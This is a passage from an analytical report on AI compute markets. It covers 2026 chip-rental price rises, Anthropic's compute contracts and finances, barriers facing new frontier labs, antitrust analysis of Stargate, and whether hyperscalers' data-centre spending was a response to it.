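Rents for AI chips rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% by May. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for H100s, as well as price spikes in memory. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days. If rents rise 30%, a developer with a fixed budget gets 23% less compute. That increase also offsets about a year of hardware progress, since chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

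Stargate's own sites can explain only a small part of this. In April 2026 Abilene had about 255,000 H100e working, less than 2% of the compute running worldwide. Even if suppliers couldn't respond at all, the formula with the same invented elasticity of demand gives a price rise of about 3%. OpenAI's orders for chips not yet delivered may have tightened the market further, and it was renting a great deal of compute outside Stargate. But Anthropic, which complained about the prices, was also helping to raise them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic together are the most likely cause, and SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic's soaring sales, the popularity of open-weight models and newly funded labs.

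Over a year or more, the supply of AI compute has responded strongly to demand. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute that year as in 2024. But supply is inelastic for months at a time, which is long enough to hurt a company that needs chips now.

Power equipment takes longer to get, but rivals with enough money can buy a place in the queue. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had taken over a Texas firm's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, a modest addition to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a data centre. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company.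 *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic had warned investors on 2 November that access to power could limit its expansion.

### Chips other than Nvidia's

Abilene runs on Nvidia chips, but frontier developers have other choices. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s on one campus in Indiana, or about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute. Google rents many of its TPUs to Anthropic. AMD has promised Anthropic 2 gigawatts of chips and an investment of up to $5 billion, according to Forkast.

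Switching between chips or cloud companies takes work. Anthropic told investors that it took "years of significant investment" to build software that decides which jobs to run on which chips and at which cloud company (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A small lab without such software has less choice than the list of chips suggests.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are made by the same Taiwanese manufacturer as Nvidia's chips, TSMC, so a shortage in its factories affects all three companies. Google and Amazon also develop AI themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders. If Google and Amazon both kept their chips for themselves, Anthropic would be in serious trouble regardless of what OpenAI did.

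### What happens to unused capacity

Other companies can take capacity that OpenAI gives up, as Microsoft did at Abilene and Narvik. But these cases are weak evidence about resale, because OpenAI had not signed for the space in either one and the owners were free to find someone else. It is unclear whether OpenAI's leases would let it sublet chips it had already contracted for. The takeovers also didn't directly benefit an independent rival, since Microsoft is also OpenAI's supplier.

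SpaceX is a much better example of resale. It owns SpaceXAI, a frontier developer that trains its own models, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. The contract also covers part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI lists Google as another SpaceX tenant. Evidently, a developer with chips it can't use profitably may choose to rent them to a competitor rather than leave that competitor short of compute.

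### How Anthropic got its compute

Anthropic had rich backers from the start of the Stargate period. By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in it and Google had invested $3 billion, Lazzaro reported. Most of its compute deals came later, when demand for its coding products surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

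| Date | Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Azure services | $30 billion |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPUs, 2027–2031 | Undisclosed |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW, mainly Trainium, over ten years | Over $100 billion |
| April 2026 | CoreWeave | Cloud capacity | – |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Up to $15 billion a year |
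| August 2026 | Nscale | 460 MW for six years | $45 billion |
| From September 2026 | Data-centre partners | Sites that Anthropic leases directly | $125.2 billion over five years |

The Amazon and Google terms come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and the Nscale terms come from Kobie's *Reports* (2026). Forlini writes that by October Anthropic had signed further deals with SpaceX that brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

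Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ. Forlini gives $542–567 billion, of which $417 billion is for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 and the rest is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gets roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because the sources count leases differently. Even the lowest is well above OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle.

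The SpaceX rental is the best evidence of what a rival must pay to get chips quickly. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A year at the full rate comes to more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying SpaceX a large premium, and a rough check supports this. At the end of 2024, Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent (H100e). The 30% rise in rents would bring that to $2.54. At that rate, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would rent about 675,000 H100e, but Colossus 1 has only about 300,000. Unless Anthropic also got around 375,000 from Colossus 2, it is paying more than $2.54. This comparison probably overstates the premium a little, since much of what Anthropic rented in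 2024 was probably cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

The Nscale deal looks more ordinary. It costs about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's deal with Oracle would cost $13 billion per gigawatt per year if all 4.5 gigawatts were available for the whole five years. Oracle's sites open gradually, so OpenAI's real price is higher and may be about the same as the Nscale price.

Anthropic also gets less security for what it pays SpaceX. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk could in principle take back a large part of a competitor's compute. OpenAI's 20-year lease at PORTS-Pike has no known clause like this.

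To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic is now leasing data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners secure the land and power and run the buildings. But it still depends on Google and Amazon, its second and third largest infrastructure partners in 2026, at $20 billion and $15 billion. The largest is Broadcom, with up to $42 billion of potential financing. In one financing arrangement described by Forkast, a company set up for the purpose buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Its lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating, much as OpenAI's financing in Ohio relies on a supplier's credit.

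### How revenue paid for it

Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to cover its compute costs. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, about half its revenue, and made its first operating profit.

By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The combined $12.1 billion in spending is hard to reconcile with the second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion, because it would mean that Anthropic spent more in the first quarter than in the second, when its compute spending was reportedly doubling. The research figure may include costs that the quarterly one leaves out.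 Revenue exceeded compute spending in both sets of figures.

Anthropic's future commitments equal about eight years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June its customers were contractually bound to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 2% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Investors' money covers part of the difference for now. Mowshowitz finds that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. If growth stops, Anthropic will have much the same problem as OpenAI.

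Anthropic's growth also counts against the idea that the developer with the most compute pulls ahead. OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by early April 2026, compared with $24 billion for OpenAI in March. Anthropic was therefore earning about $25,000 a year for each H100e it had in December, and OpenAI about $14,000. The companies may count revenue differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good product can make up for having much less compute.

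Tunguz blames the compute shortage for outages at Anthropic, and says it forced OpenAI to cancel products too. If Stargate was meant to keep OpenAI supplied while others went without, it wasn't doing so in the spring of 2026.

### Can a newcomer still get in?

A company founded today could not easily copy Anthropic, which already had billions of dollars in revenue and two hyperscalers as shareholders when the price of renting chips rose sharply. Tunguz expects start-ups to compete more on access to infrastructure than on how fast they improve their products, and cites a Bank of America forecast that demand will exceed supply through 2029. He is a venture investor, so he hears about this from the companies that are short of chips. But SemiAnalysis lists newly funded labs among the buyers who drove prices up, so some newcomers are getting compute.

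Posted prices suggest that the squeeze is mostly on the newest chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks 75 providers and compares the median price per chip-hour in October 2024 and November 2026:

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest (released 2024 or later) | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Modern (2020–2023, including the H100) | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

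The first row exaggerates the rise. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were not yet available to rent in October 2024, so the early median probably reflects AMD's cheaper MI300X. Prices in the modern group rose by 19% in two years, less than the 40% SemiAnalysis reports for H100s, perhaps because the group mixes H100s with weaker chips. A posted price also doesn't guarantee that anyone has thousands of connected chips to rent out.

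A well-funded newcomer might still be able to afford to train a large model. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this history would take 950 years to train on one H100 at peak speed. At a third of peak, it would take 2,850 years, or 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $40 million at $1.60 an hour. About 11,400 H100s running at that slower speed could finish in three months.

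DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did something like this more cheaply. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its open-weight model V3 had taken 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and would have cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, though critics of the idea that only giants can compete often cite it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and training compute in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer that has to work out for itself how to build a good model needs far more money than the final run costs.

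Matching any given model takes less compute over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold each year, not counting improvements in chips. If this continues, a lab can train the equivalent of a two-year-old model with an eighth of the compute.

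The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a lab with a fixed budget can afford a tenth of a frontier run, and gets 30% more compute for its money each year. After one year, it can afford only about a thirty-fifth of a new frontier run. The lab's models keep improving, but they fall further behind the best ones in compute. The leading companies also keep many of their better methods secret.

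Whether this shuts newcomers out depends on what customers want. Epoch AI judges open-weight models such as DeepSeek's to be "not too far behind in quality", and SemiAnalysis reports that their use soared in 2026. A company can therefore build a business without training at the frontier. Joining the frontier without the backing of a hyperscaler or several very rich investors seems much harder.

Universities stopped competing to train frontier models well before Stargate. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed academic researchers about their hardware and measured what they could train on it. They found that a lab with four good chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. That was better than many academics expected, but the model was a thousand times smaller than the hypothetical one above. Higher rents make such work more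 expensive, but universities already could not afford to train frontier models in 2024. Open-weight models at least let them study something much closer to the frontier than they could train.

### What antitrust authorities and scholars have said

On 17 January 2025, four days before the White House launch, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received revenue-sharing rights and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to compute and talent, make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude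 that any of this was illegal.

Switching providers has since become easier for the two developers in the report. OpenAI can sell through any cloud, and Anthropic rents compute from at least six companies. The report's concern about information remains more relevant than its concern about switching, as Anthropic now gives its own investors the same warning.

The FTC had begun its inquiry under Lina Khan, who was about to leave, and Lazzaro expected big AI deals to face less scrutiny after her departure. The British competition authority had also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but decided in March 2025 that it could not review it as a merger because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. One specialist interviewed in GZERO Media's *Antitrust regulators zero in on AI* argued that authorities should treat joint ventures and strategic partnerships more leniently.

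On Stargate's first day, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said it raised "massive antitrust concerns" and would concentrate power even if its structure kept it within the law, according to Public Citizen's *Concerns About New AI Joint Venture From OpenAI, Others*. Ten months later, no regulator had challenged it. Tully (2025), in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’*, found that the word "antitrust" never came up in a three-and-a-half-hour Senate hearing at which Altman praised the project.

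Tully could find only one detailed legal analysis, by Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School. Singh thinks there is plenty of competition in models and apps. She is worried about chips and cloud services, where there were already few firms and Stargate makes several of them partners. Under the Clayton Act, a court can block a joint venture that will probably harm future competition. For example, Singh says Oracle used to put pressure on Microsoft with lower prices and might stop once the two were partners. Microsoft might likewise give up designing chips that compete with Nvidia's and Arm's. She also invokes the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, because Stargate would replace several independent decision-makers with one.

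If Singh is right, OpenAI's rivals would pay more for chips and cloud services, even if nobody refused to sell to them. One objection is that the joint venture's partners still compete for one another's customers. Singh answers that such markets often look competitive at first, until the firms realise that competing less is more profitable.

Her argument fits the company described in the launch statement better than what followed. The joint venture had no staff a year later. OpenAI negotiates with its partners separately and has ordered chips from Nvidia's competitors, and Microsoft is still designing its own chips. Separate contracts can also violate the Sherman Act, so the venture's failure doesn't rule out a violation, but there is less reason to expect the partners to coordinate without a shared company.

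A plaintiff challenging OpenAI's long contracts would have to show that they close off a large part of the market. In the government's case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court wrote in 2001 that exclusive contracts usually had to cover roughly 40–50% of a market. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. The plaintiff could argue for a narrower market, such as the newest chips in very large clusters, where OpenAI's share would be higher.

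Under the clearest exclusive term in any known Stargate contract, Nvidia reserves PORTS-Pike for its own hardware. This term protects Nvidia, but OpenAI's rivals are still free to buy from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

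## Did Stargate make rivals build matching projects?

The available evidence suggests that Stargate mostly did not make rivals build matching projects. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI had all announced very large AI data centres before 21 January 2025, and the big technology companies' spending then grew at roughly the pace it had reached in 2024. Stargate may have changed when some plans became public and how big a few later campuses are, with Meta the most likely example.

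### Three explanations

There are three plausible explanations for why everybody built at once, and each predicts something different.

- Stargate provoked its rivals, who would otherwise have built much less. Their big projects should then mostly date from after the launch, and their spending should have jumped above its earlier trend.
- Rivals were already building, for the same reasons as OpenAI. Their projects should then predate the launch, and spending should have carried on much as before.
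- Stargate changed the timing or size of particular projects. The overall trend might then hardly move, but some companies would have enlarged their plans or brought them forward soon after the launch.

The January 2025 launch does not cleanly separate rivals' earlier plans from their responses to Stargate. The Information had reported Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion Stargate plan in March 2024, so a rival could have started reacting ten months before the White House event. Data centres are also slow to build. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an annual review of technology companies' capital spending by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald, notes that any one year's spending has been "in process for years". A company that decided in January 2025 to respond to Stargate might have had little to show for it until 2026 or 2027.

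### What the rivals had already announced

| Company | Before 21 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Wisconsin campus, $3.3 billion (May 2024); about $80 billion for AI data centres in the year to June 2025 (3 January 2025) | Wisconsin site presented as "Fairwater" (September 2025); a second Fairwater, in Atlanta, running by October 2025 |
| Meta | "Significant" spending growth expected in 2025 (30 October 2024); Louisiana campus, $10 billion (4 December 2024) | $60–65 billion of spending in 2025 (24 January 2025); another $50 billion for Louisiana |
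| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 running in Memphis (August 2024); plan for a million chips (December 2024) | Colossus 2 running by October 2025; over $74 billion for campuses in Arizona and Texas (12 November 2026) |
| Amazon | Indiana campus, $11 billion (April 2024); Project Rainier, for Anthropic (December 2024) | About $105 billion of spending in 2025 (February 2025); Indiana campus running by June 2025 |
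| Google | Spending in 2024 to be "notably larger" than in 2023 (early 2024) | $75 billion of spending in 2025 (February 2025); $195–205 billion in 2026 |

Stargate can't have caused Microsoft's $80 billion plan. Microsoft published the plan in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) on 3 January, before Stargate was announced and halfway through the financial year the plan covered.

Microsoft was slowing its expansion around the time Stargate launched. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* describes a pause that began in late 2024, when Microsoft slowed construction, gave up gigawatts of leases and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, a message it reversed a quarter later. The pause came while Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their exclusive arrangement, so some of what Oracle built for OpenAI probably replaced what Microsoft would have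 built for it, rather than prompting Microsoft to build a matching project.

Meta had also chosen its Louisiana site before the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Picks Northeast Louisiana as AI Optimized Data Center Site* (2024) dates the announcement to 4 December. On 24 January Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company was building a data centre of more than 2 gigawatts that would cover "a significant part of Manhattan". Data Center Dynamics noted that this was the Louisiana project. The size was not really new either, because Entergy, the local utility, had asked regulators in autumn 2024 to approve about 2.3 gigawatts of gas plants for the site.

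Meta's later expansion in Louisiana is stronger evidence that rivals were matching Stargate. Meta has committed another $50 billion and now plans 5 gigawatts of IT power there, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Data Center in Louisiana*. That is about three-quarters of the IT power that the six main Stargate campuses will have combined.

Musk's company, xAI, was ahead of Stargate from the start. Colossus 1 ran its first job on 30 August 2024, according to the investment firm BOND, just before Crusoe started putting up buildings at Abilene. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built the site in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. Epoch AI dates the doubling to mid-February 2025, which would mean it took five and a half months. By either account, xAI was well into the expansion when Stargate launched.

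Colossus 2 is more likely to have been a response to Stargate. xAI bought the site in March 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 280,000 H100 chips running by October. But xAI already planned to have a million chips and would have needed a second site whatever OpenAI did.

SpaceX announced its newest AI campuses 22 months after Stargate's launch. The larger one, in Cochise County, Arizona, would draw up to 6 gigawatts and cost about $50 billion, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026). That is $8.3 billion per gigawatt, too little to include the chips. At Abilene's ratio of IT power to whole-site power and Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per IT gigawatt, the finished campus would cost about $157 billion. SpaceX doesn't have permission to build it yet. The county will hold a planning hearing on 9 December 2026, and a petition against the project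 has 2,400 signatures. If SpaceX was responding to OpenAI at all, it may have been responding to the PORTS-Pike lease, which OpenAI had signed only three months earlier.

The opening dates of other sites also suggest that work on them began before Stargate's launch. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus had 300,000 H100 equivalents running by late June 2025, five months after the launch, and that Microsoft's Atlanta site had 370,000 by mid-October. Abilene was built at a record pace and still took about 16 months from land clearing to its first live buildings. If Amazon had started after the launch, it would have had to build three times as fast. xAI built at a similar pace in Memphis, but it was fitting out an existing factory.

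Abilene has never been the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI lists the record holders since September 2024 as, in order, Colossus 1, Amazon's Indiana campus, Microsoft's Atlanta site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and Colossus 2. When Abilene opened, it had less than half the compute of the Indiana campus. Rivals had already built more than Stargate, so if they were trying to match it, they were matching the capacity OpenAI had promised.

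### Did spending jump after the launch?

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Platformonomics adds up this spending for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the companies' own guidance for 2026, as of October. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has a similar series that starts earlier.

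| Year | Platformonomics, four companies | Growth | Vanguard | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | $159 billion | – |
| 2023 | $155 billion | – | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% | $241 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% | $416 billion | 73% |
| 2026 (guidance or forecast) | $720–740 billion | 73–78% | $777 billion | 87% |

The sharpest change in growth came between 2023 and 2024, a year too early for the White House launch to have caused it. *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*, which covers a wider group of companies, found year-on-year growth of 26%, 53%, 61% and 78% in the four quarters of 2024 and called such rates unsustainable. Growth slowed to 67% in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Webscale Market Tracker, 1q25*.

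The press report of March 2024 may have added to that year's acceleration, but at least one company had decided earlier to spend more. Ruth Porat, then Google's finance chief, said when presenting the results for the end of 2023 that spending in 2024 would be "notably larger", according to S&P Global. That was about two months before the report made the name Stargate public.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Companies define capital spending differently, so Epoch AI used their regulatory filings to count cash spending and new finance leases the same way for each. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from this trend that the companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to *The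 Epoch Brief* (2026).

This is good evidence that spending is growing steadily, but it doesn't clearly show whether Stargate made rivals spend more. Epoch AI fitted the trend to data that include 2025, so any increase Stargate caused that year would already be part of the trend. The data also include Oracle, which raised its planned annual spending to $50 billion in December 2025, according to CIO Dive. Oracle is building most of the Stargate campuses, so part of its spending is on Stargate itself rather than a response to it.

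A fairer test starts with what the four companies spent in 2024, before the launch, and asks what they would have spent if growth had simply continued:

expected spending after t years = $251 billion × (1 + growth rate)^t

| Assumed yearly growth | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, the four companies' rate in 2024 | $407 billion | $659 billion |
| 70%, Epoch AI's trend | $427 billion | $725 billion |
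| 78%, the wider group's rate in late 2024 | $447 billion | $795 billion |
| What happened, or guidance | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

On the lowest of these assumptions, the companies spent $9 billion more than expected in 2025 and will exceed expectations by $60–80 billion in 2026. On the highest, their spending is lower than expected in both years. So the data can't rule out that Stargate added tens of billions of dollars to their spending, at most about a tenth of what they now spend in a year. But the data do make it hard to believe that the launch set off the boom.

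A late effect is still possible. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, well above the 70% trend, and spending on buildings planned in response to Stargate would have peaked at about that time. But demand had also surged by then, and memory and other parts had become more expensive, so the timing alone is weak evidence of an effect.

What the companies told investors just after the launch is better evidence of whether they reacted to Stargate than what they eventually spent. If Stargate had alarmed them, their plans for 2025 should have shown it. The table uses figures from Platformonomics and leaves out Microsoft, which doesn't give guidance for calendar years.

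| Company | Growth in 2024 | Plan for 2025, as of early 2025 | Growth that implied | Actual growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 57% | About $105 billion | 25% | 61% |
| Google | 63% | $75 billion | 43% | 74% |
| Meta | 40% | $60–65 billion | 53–66% | 84% |

Two weeks after the launch, Amazon and Google were both planning to increase capital spending more slowly than in 2024. Companies often spend more than they forecast. In October 2024, for example, Amazon said it would spend $75 billion that year, and it spent $83.9 billion. Still, all three companies exceeded their 2025 plans by a wide margin, so most of the extra growth came from something that happened, or that they noticed, after February.

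Meta is the exception, because it planned to increase spending faster than it had in 2024. At its 2024 growth rate, it would have spent about $55 billion in 2025, and its guidance was $5–10 billion higher. That difference is a reasonable upper limit on what Stargate could have added to Meta's plan in the three days before Zuckerberg's post. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Meta (2024) had told investors in October that it expected "significant capital expenditures growth in 2025", and a company of that size doesn't normally rewrite its yearly budget in three days.

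A company can change the date of an announcement more easily than its budget. Meta was due to report its results on 29 January and would presumably have given its spending plan then. Zuckerberg published the plan five days early, while Stargate was in the news. The early release may be the best-documented effect of Stargate on a rival, if Stargate did prompt it.

### What executives gave as reasons

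Few executives have named Stargate when explaining their own spending. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closest. Asked on CNBC the day after the launch whether Stargate's backers had the money, he replied that he was "good for my $80 billion". He was comparing himself with Stargate, but Microsoft had published its $80 billion plan 19 days earlier.

Zuckerberg's post of 24 January didn't mention Stargate. He wrote that 2025 would be "a defining year for AI" and that Meta wanted the computers for an assistant with more than a billion users, a leading model, and an AI engineer to write code for its own research, according to the text TechRadar printed. His prepared remarks in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) were similar. He spoke of investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the long term, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that most of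 the spending in 2025 would go to the core business of social media and advertising.

But Zuckerberg also gave a reason that sounds like racing, saying that whichever company first built an AI engineer as good as a mid-level human one would have "a meaningful advantage" in using it to advance its research. A year later, Meta's motive was more openly competitive. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that the company was trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after falling behind them in 2025. Zuckerberg had promised Meta's new superintelligence lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta seems to have been reacting more to its rivals' models and the weakness of its own than to anyone's data centres.

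The other four companies had given their reasons before the launch. Platformonomics (2024) noted that in August 2024 all four told investors, in one form or another, that the risk of investing too little in AI was greater than the risk of investing too much. That is a competitive motive too, because a company that overbuilds can use the spare servers for something else, while one that underbuilds may lose its customers for good. Executives evidently thought this way already, without a $500 billion announcement to prompt them.

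Amazon still talks in much the same terms. In October 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it would be more convenient if the growth were spread over 25 years.

Companies' public explanations are weak evidence about their motives. Shareholders like to hear that demand is strong, and no chief executive wants to say that the company is spending $60 billion to match Stargate. Companies also had a political reason to announce big numbers in January 2025. Microsoft addressed its post to the incoming administration, and Zuckerberg praised the new administration on Meta's earnings call. With a new president to impress and yearly results due, several companies would probably have published large plans that month even without Stargate.

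### Demand, DeepSeek and credit

Demand for AI explains most of the spending on its own. Amazon and Microsoft were already short of AI capacity in August 2024. Microsoft nearly doubled its investment to $20 billion in the quarter ending in September 2024, after AI work had strained its cloud, according to CFO Dive. In 2026, two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens (word fragments) the world's computers could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold. They stress that the two figures are hard to compare, but the gap is big enough that it would remain even if the estimates were well off. Demand was also the main theme of the companies' earnings reports in October 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Amazon expected its cloud business to grow more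 than 40% in each of the next two years.

OpenAI is itself a large part of that demand, though, as the cloud companies' backlogs show, so it did make other companies build more by promising to pay them. This differs from provoking rivals in an important way. A cloud company building for OpenAI will stop if OpenAI stops paying, whereas a rival might build even more if it thought OpenAI was about to pull ahead.

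DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day before the White House event, complicates the timing. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day because investors feared that cheap models would need far fewer chips. If those investors had been right, spending plans should have fallen. On Meta's results call, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" about what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure, but he still expected heavy investment to be a strategic advantage, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*.

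DeepSeek could also have pushed Meta to spend more. Meta wanted its open model, Llama, to become the standard, and R1 was a very good new open alternative from China. Zuckerberg said the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction" that there should be an American open standard. So even if something that week did make Meta spend more, it could have been DeepSeek rather than Stargate. No one can tell which from the dates, because Meta's post came four days after R1's release and three days after Stargate's launch.

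Cheap credit is a poor explanation for how the boom started. Credit wasn't particularly cheap in January 2025, when the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate stood at 4.25–4.5%, against nearly zero three years earlier. The four companies also had little need to borrow. In 2025 their businesses brought in $580 billion in operating cash, and they put 72% of it into capital spending, with shares ranging from 56% at Google to 97% at Amazon.

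Credit matters much more in 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and the four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous year had fallen by 70%, to $62 billion. Meta has also moved some of its construction off its books. It owns only 20% of a $27 billion Louisiana project, pays to use the data centres, and guarantees the other investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease. Google sold a 100-year bond that drew orders for ten times the amount on sale. Meta and Amazon would probably have to slow down without willing lenders, but the lenders did not make the decision to build.

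Stargate differs from the projects it supposedly inspired partly in how it was financed. Neoclouds and OpenAI's own suppliers had to borrow from the beginning, while most of Stargate's rivals could pay for their 2025 plans out of profits from advertising, software and shopping.

### Governments

Governments cited Stargate more readily than companies did. On 9 February 2025, the day before a summit on AI in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. Relative to the size of each country's economy, it was about twice as large as Stargate. Much of the money was foreign, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a campus of up to one gigawatt. France and the Emirates must have been negotiating that deal for some time, so Stargate probably influenced how Macron described the project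 more than the decision to build it. Two days after his announcement, the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN, the European physics laboratory, rather than to Stargate. The Commission had already chosen the sites of seven smaller "AI factories" in December 2024, before Stargate was announced. Britain's plan to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030 also predated Stargate, by eight days.

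### New developers or bigger ones?

Almost all the large projects went to companies that were already frontier developers in January 2025. Epoch AI's list gives each site's owner and user.

| Project | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Fairwater, Atlanta and Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Prometheus and Hyperion (the Louisiana campus) | Meta | Meta |
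| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic |
| Google's campuses | Google | Mainly Google DeepMind |

OpenAI uses the Fairwater sites, so two of the best-known "rival" projects add to its own compute. Anthropic appears three times, twice as a tenant of SpaceXAI.

Two users on the list are not among the five established developers. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, shares Colossus 2 with two much larger companies. Microsoft is the more serious candidate to join the five. For years it mostly relied on OpenAI's models, but the contract the two companies revised in October 2025 left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself, and it set up a superintelligence team the following month. Stargate contributed indirectly, since OpenAI's search for other suppliers helped loosen the partnership. If Microsoft becomes a frontier developer in its own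 right, Stargate will have helped create a competitor by giving Microsoft a reason to depend less on OpenAI, rather than by provoking it to build data centres.

Meta is a borderline case. It was training large models long before Stargate, but it had fallen behind by the end of 2025 and might have dropped out of the leading group without a site like Prometheus. By late May 2026, Prometheus had about 760,000 H100e, about 50% more than Abilene had at the time. The new data centres gave Meta the compute to keep competing, but they couldn't ensure that its models would be good.

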